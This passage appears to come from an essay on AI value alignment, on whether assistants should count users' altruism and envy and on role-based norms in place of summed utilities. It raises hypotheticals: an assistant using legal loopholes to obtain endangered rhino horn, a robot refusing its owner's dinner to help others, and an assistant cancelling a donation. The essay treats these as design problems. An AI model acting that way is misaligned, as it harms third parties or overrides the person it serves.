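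Even where the boundary is clear, the data may not show which side a preference is on. *Inferring Hidden Motives* warns against treating all giving in a dictator game as altruism, and a modeller who did so would remove the wrong amount.

### Agree on norms instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether AI systems should maximize combined preferences at all. They propose that each system should follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people with a stake in the system. A system that allocates school places would follow different rules from one that helps a user buy birthday presents.

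In many jobs, people already set altruism aside when making certain decisions. A teacher who marks her nephew's exam should ignore her affection for him, though the same affection is a good reason to buy him a bicycle. The norms of marking exclude her affection, so nobody has to calculate how much it should count.

Role-based standards could also clarify what human feedback means. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that current training methods treat judgements about a particular norm as people's overall preferences. For example, one rater may choose the fairer of two answers, while another chooses the one she would rather receive. A model fitted to both raters' choices learns a mixture of the two standards, which neither rater intended.

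They also object that combining everyone's preferences fits poorly with the variety of people's values. Russell doesn't think this variety is a serious obstacle. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes his reply that a machine maximizing the sum of everyone's utilities would respect local values whenever a decision affected only the people who held them. If a decision affected people with conflicting values, somebody would have to make trade-offs, whether a machine or the United Nations was deciding. That seems right, but in this reply Russell assumes that the machine can put different people's utilities on a common scale, and he doesn't say whether their altruism and envy should be part of those utilities.

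Negotiation has problems too. Negotiators are still influenced by altruism and envy, and those who can most easily walk away have the most bargaining power. People who care about the others may concede more, so negotiation could penalize altruists much as adding up utilities does. Young children and future generations can't negotiate for themselves, so they depend on other people's altruism.

Norms also leave some cases unsettled. "Help those in greatest need" and "first come, first served" are both familiar rules for a clinic, but they conflict whenever the neediest patient arrives last. If people haven't agreed which rule takes priority, the system has to predict what they would agree to, which again requires a model of their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda, not a decisive argument.

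### An assistant that serves one person

The case for keeping altruism is strongest when an AI assistant serves only one person. Suppose Grace gives 200 dollars a month to a food bank, and an assistant manages her budget. If its model of her includes only her own interests, it will treat the donation as waste and cancel it. Avoiding double counting doesn't justify leaving out her altruism here, because the assistant isn't adding her utility to anyone else's. Grace also can't easily correct the mistake by giving from her own share, as the mother could, because the assistant controls that share.

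So the assistant should give her altruism as much weight as she does. It should also reflect her views about fairness, such as whether friends should split a bill equally or according to what they earn. If she gives out of commitment, in Sen's sense, the assistant should respect that even though giving doesn't make her feel better off.

The same argument seems to apply to Grace's envy, since ignoring it would also override her. If she wants a better car than her neighbour's, the assistant can reasonably help her find one. But it should refuse to scratch the neighbour's car for her, because that would harm the neighbour, and that reason would apply equally if she wanted it done for money. Designers can therefore keep envy in the model of what she wants and limit what the assistant may do about it.

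Those limits matter because a completely loyal assistant could be dangerous. The reader's summary of *Human Compatible* describes an assistant that finds legal loopholes to get its owner the horn of an endangered rhino. According to the summary, Russell answers that the machine should take everyone's preferences into account.

Taken literally, that answer creates the opposite problem. In the book, Russell imagines a household robot that tells its owner to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need its help more urgently. The robot may be right, but few people would buy such a robot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the ideal of a good assistant as the standard. A good human assistant puts her employer's wishes ahead of a stranger's but won't commit fraud for her employer.

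Double counting becomes a problem again when several people's assistants have to divide something. Nadia gets two dollars if her assistant reports her full utility to a system that adds up everyone's utility, but five if it reports only her own interests. In the second case, the assistant can still use its fuller model of her to decide what to do with the money. Nadia's assistant would keep all five dollars, while the mother's assistant would send three of the mother's dollars to her son.
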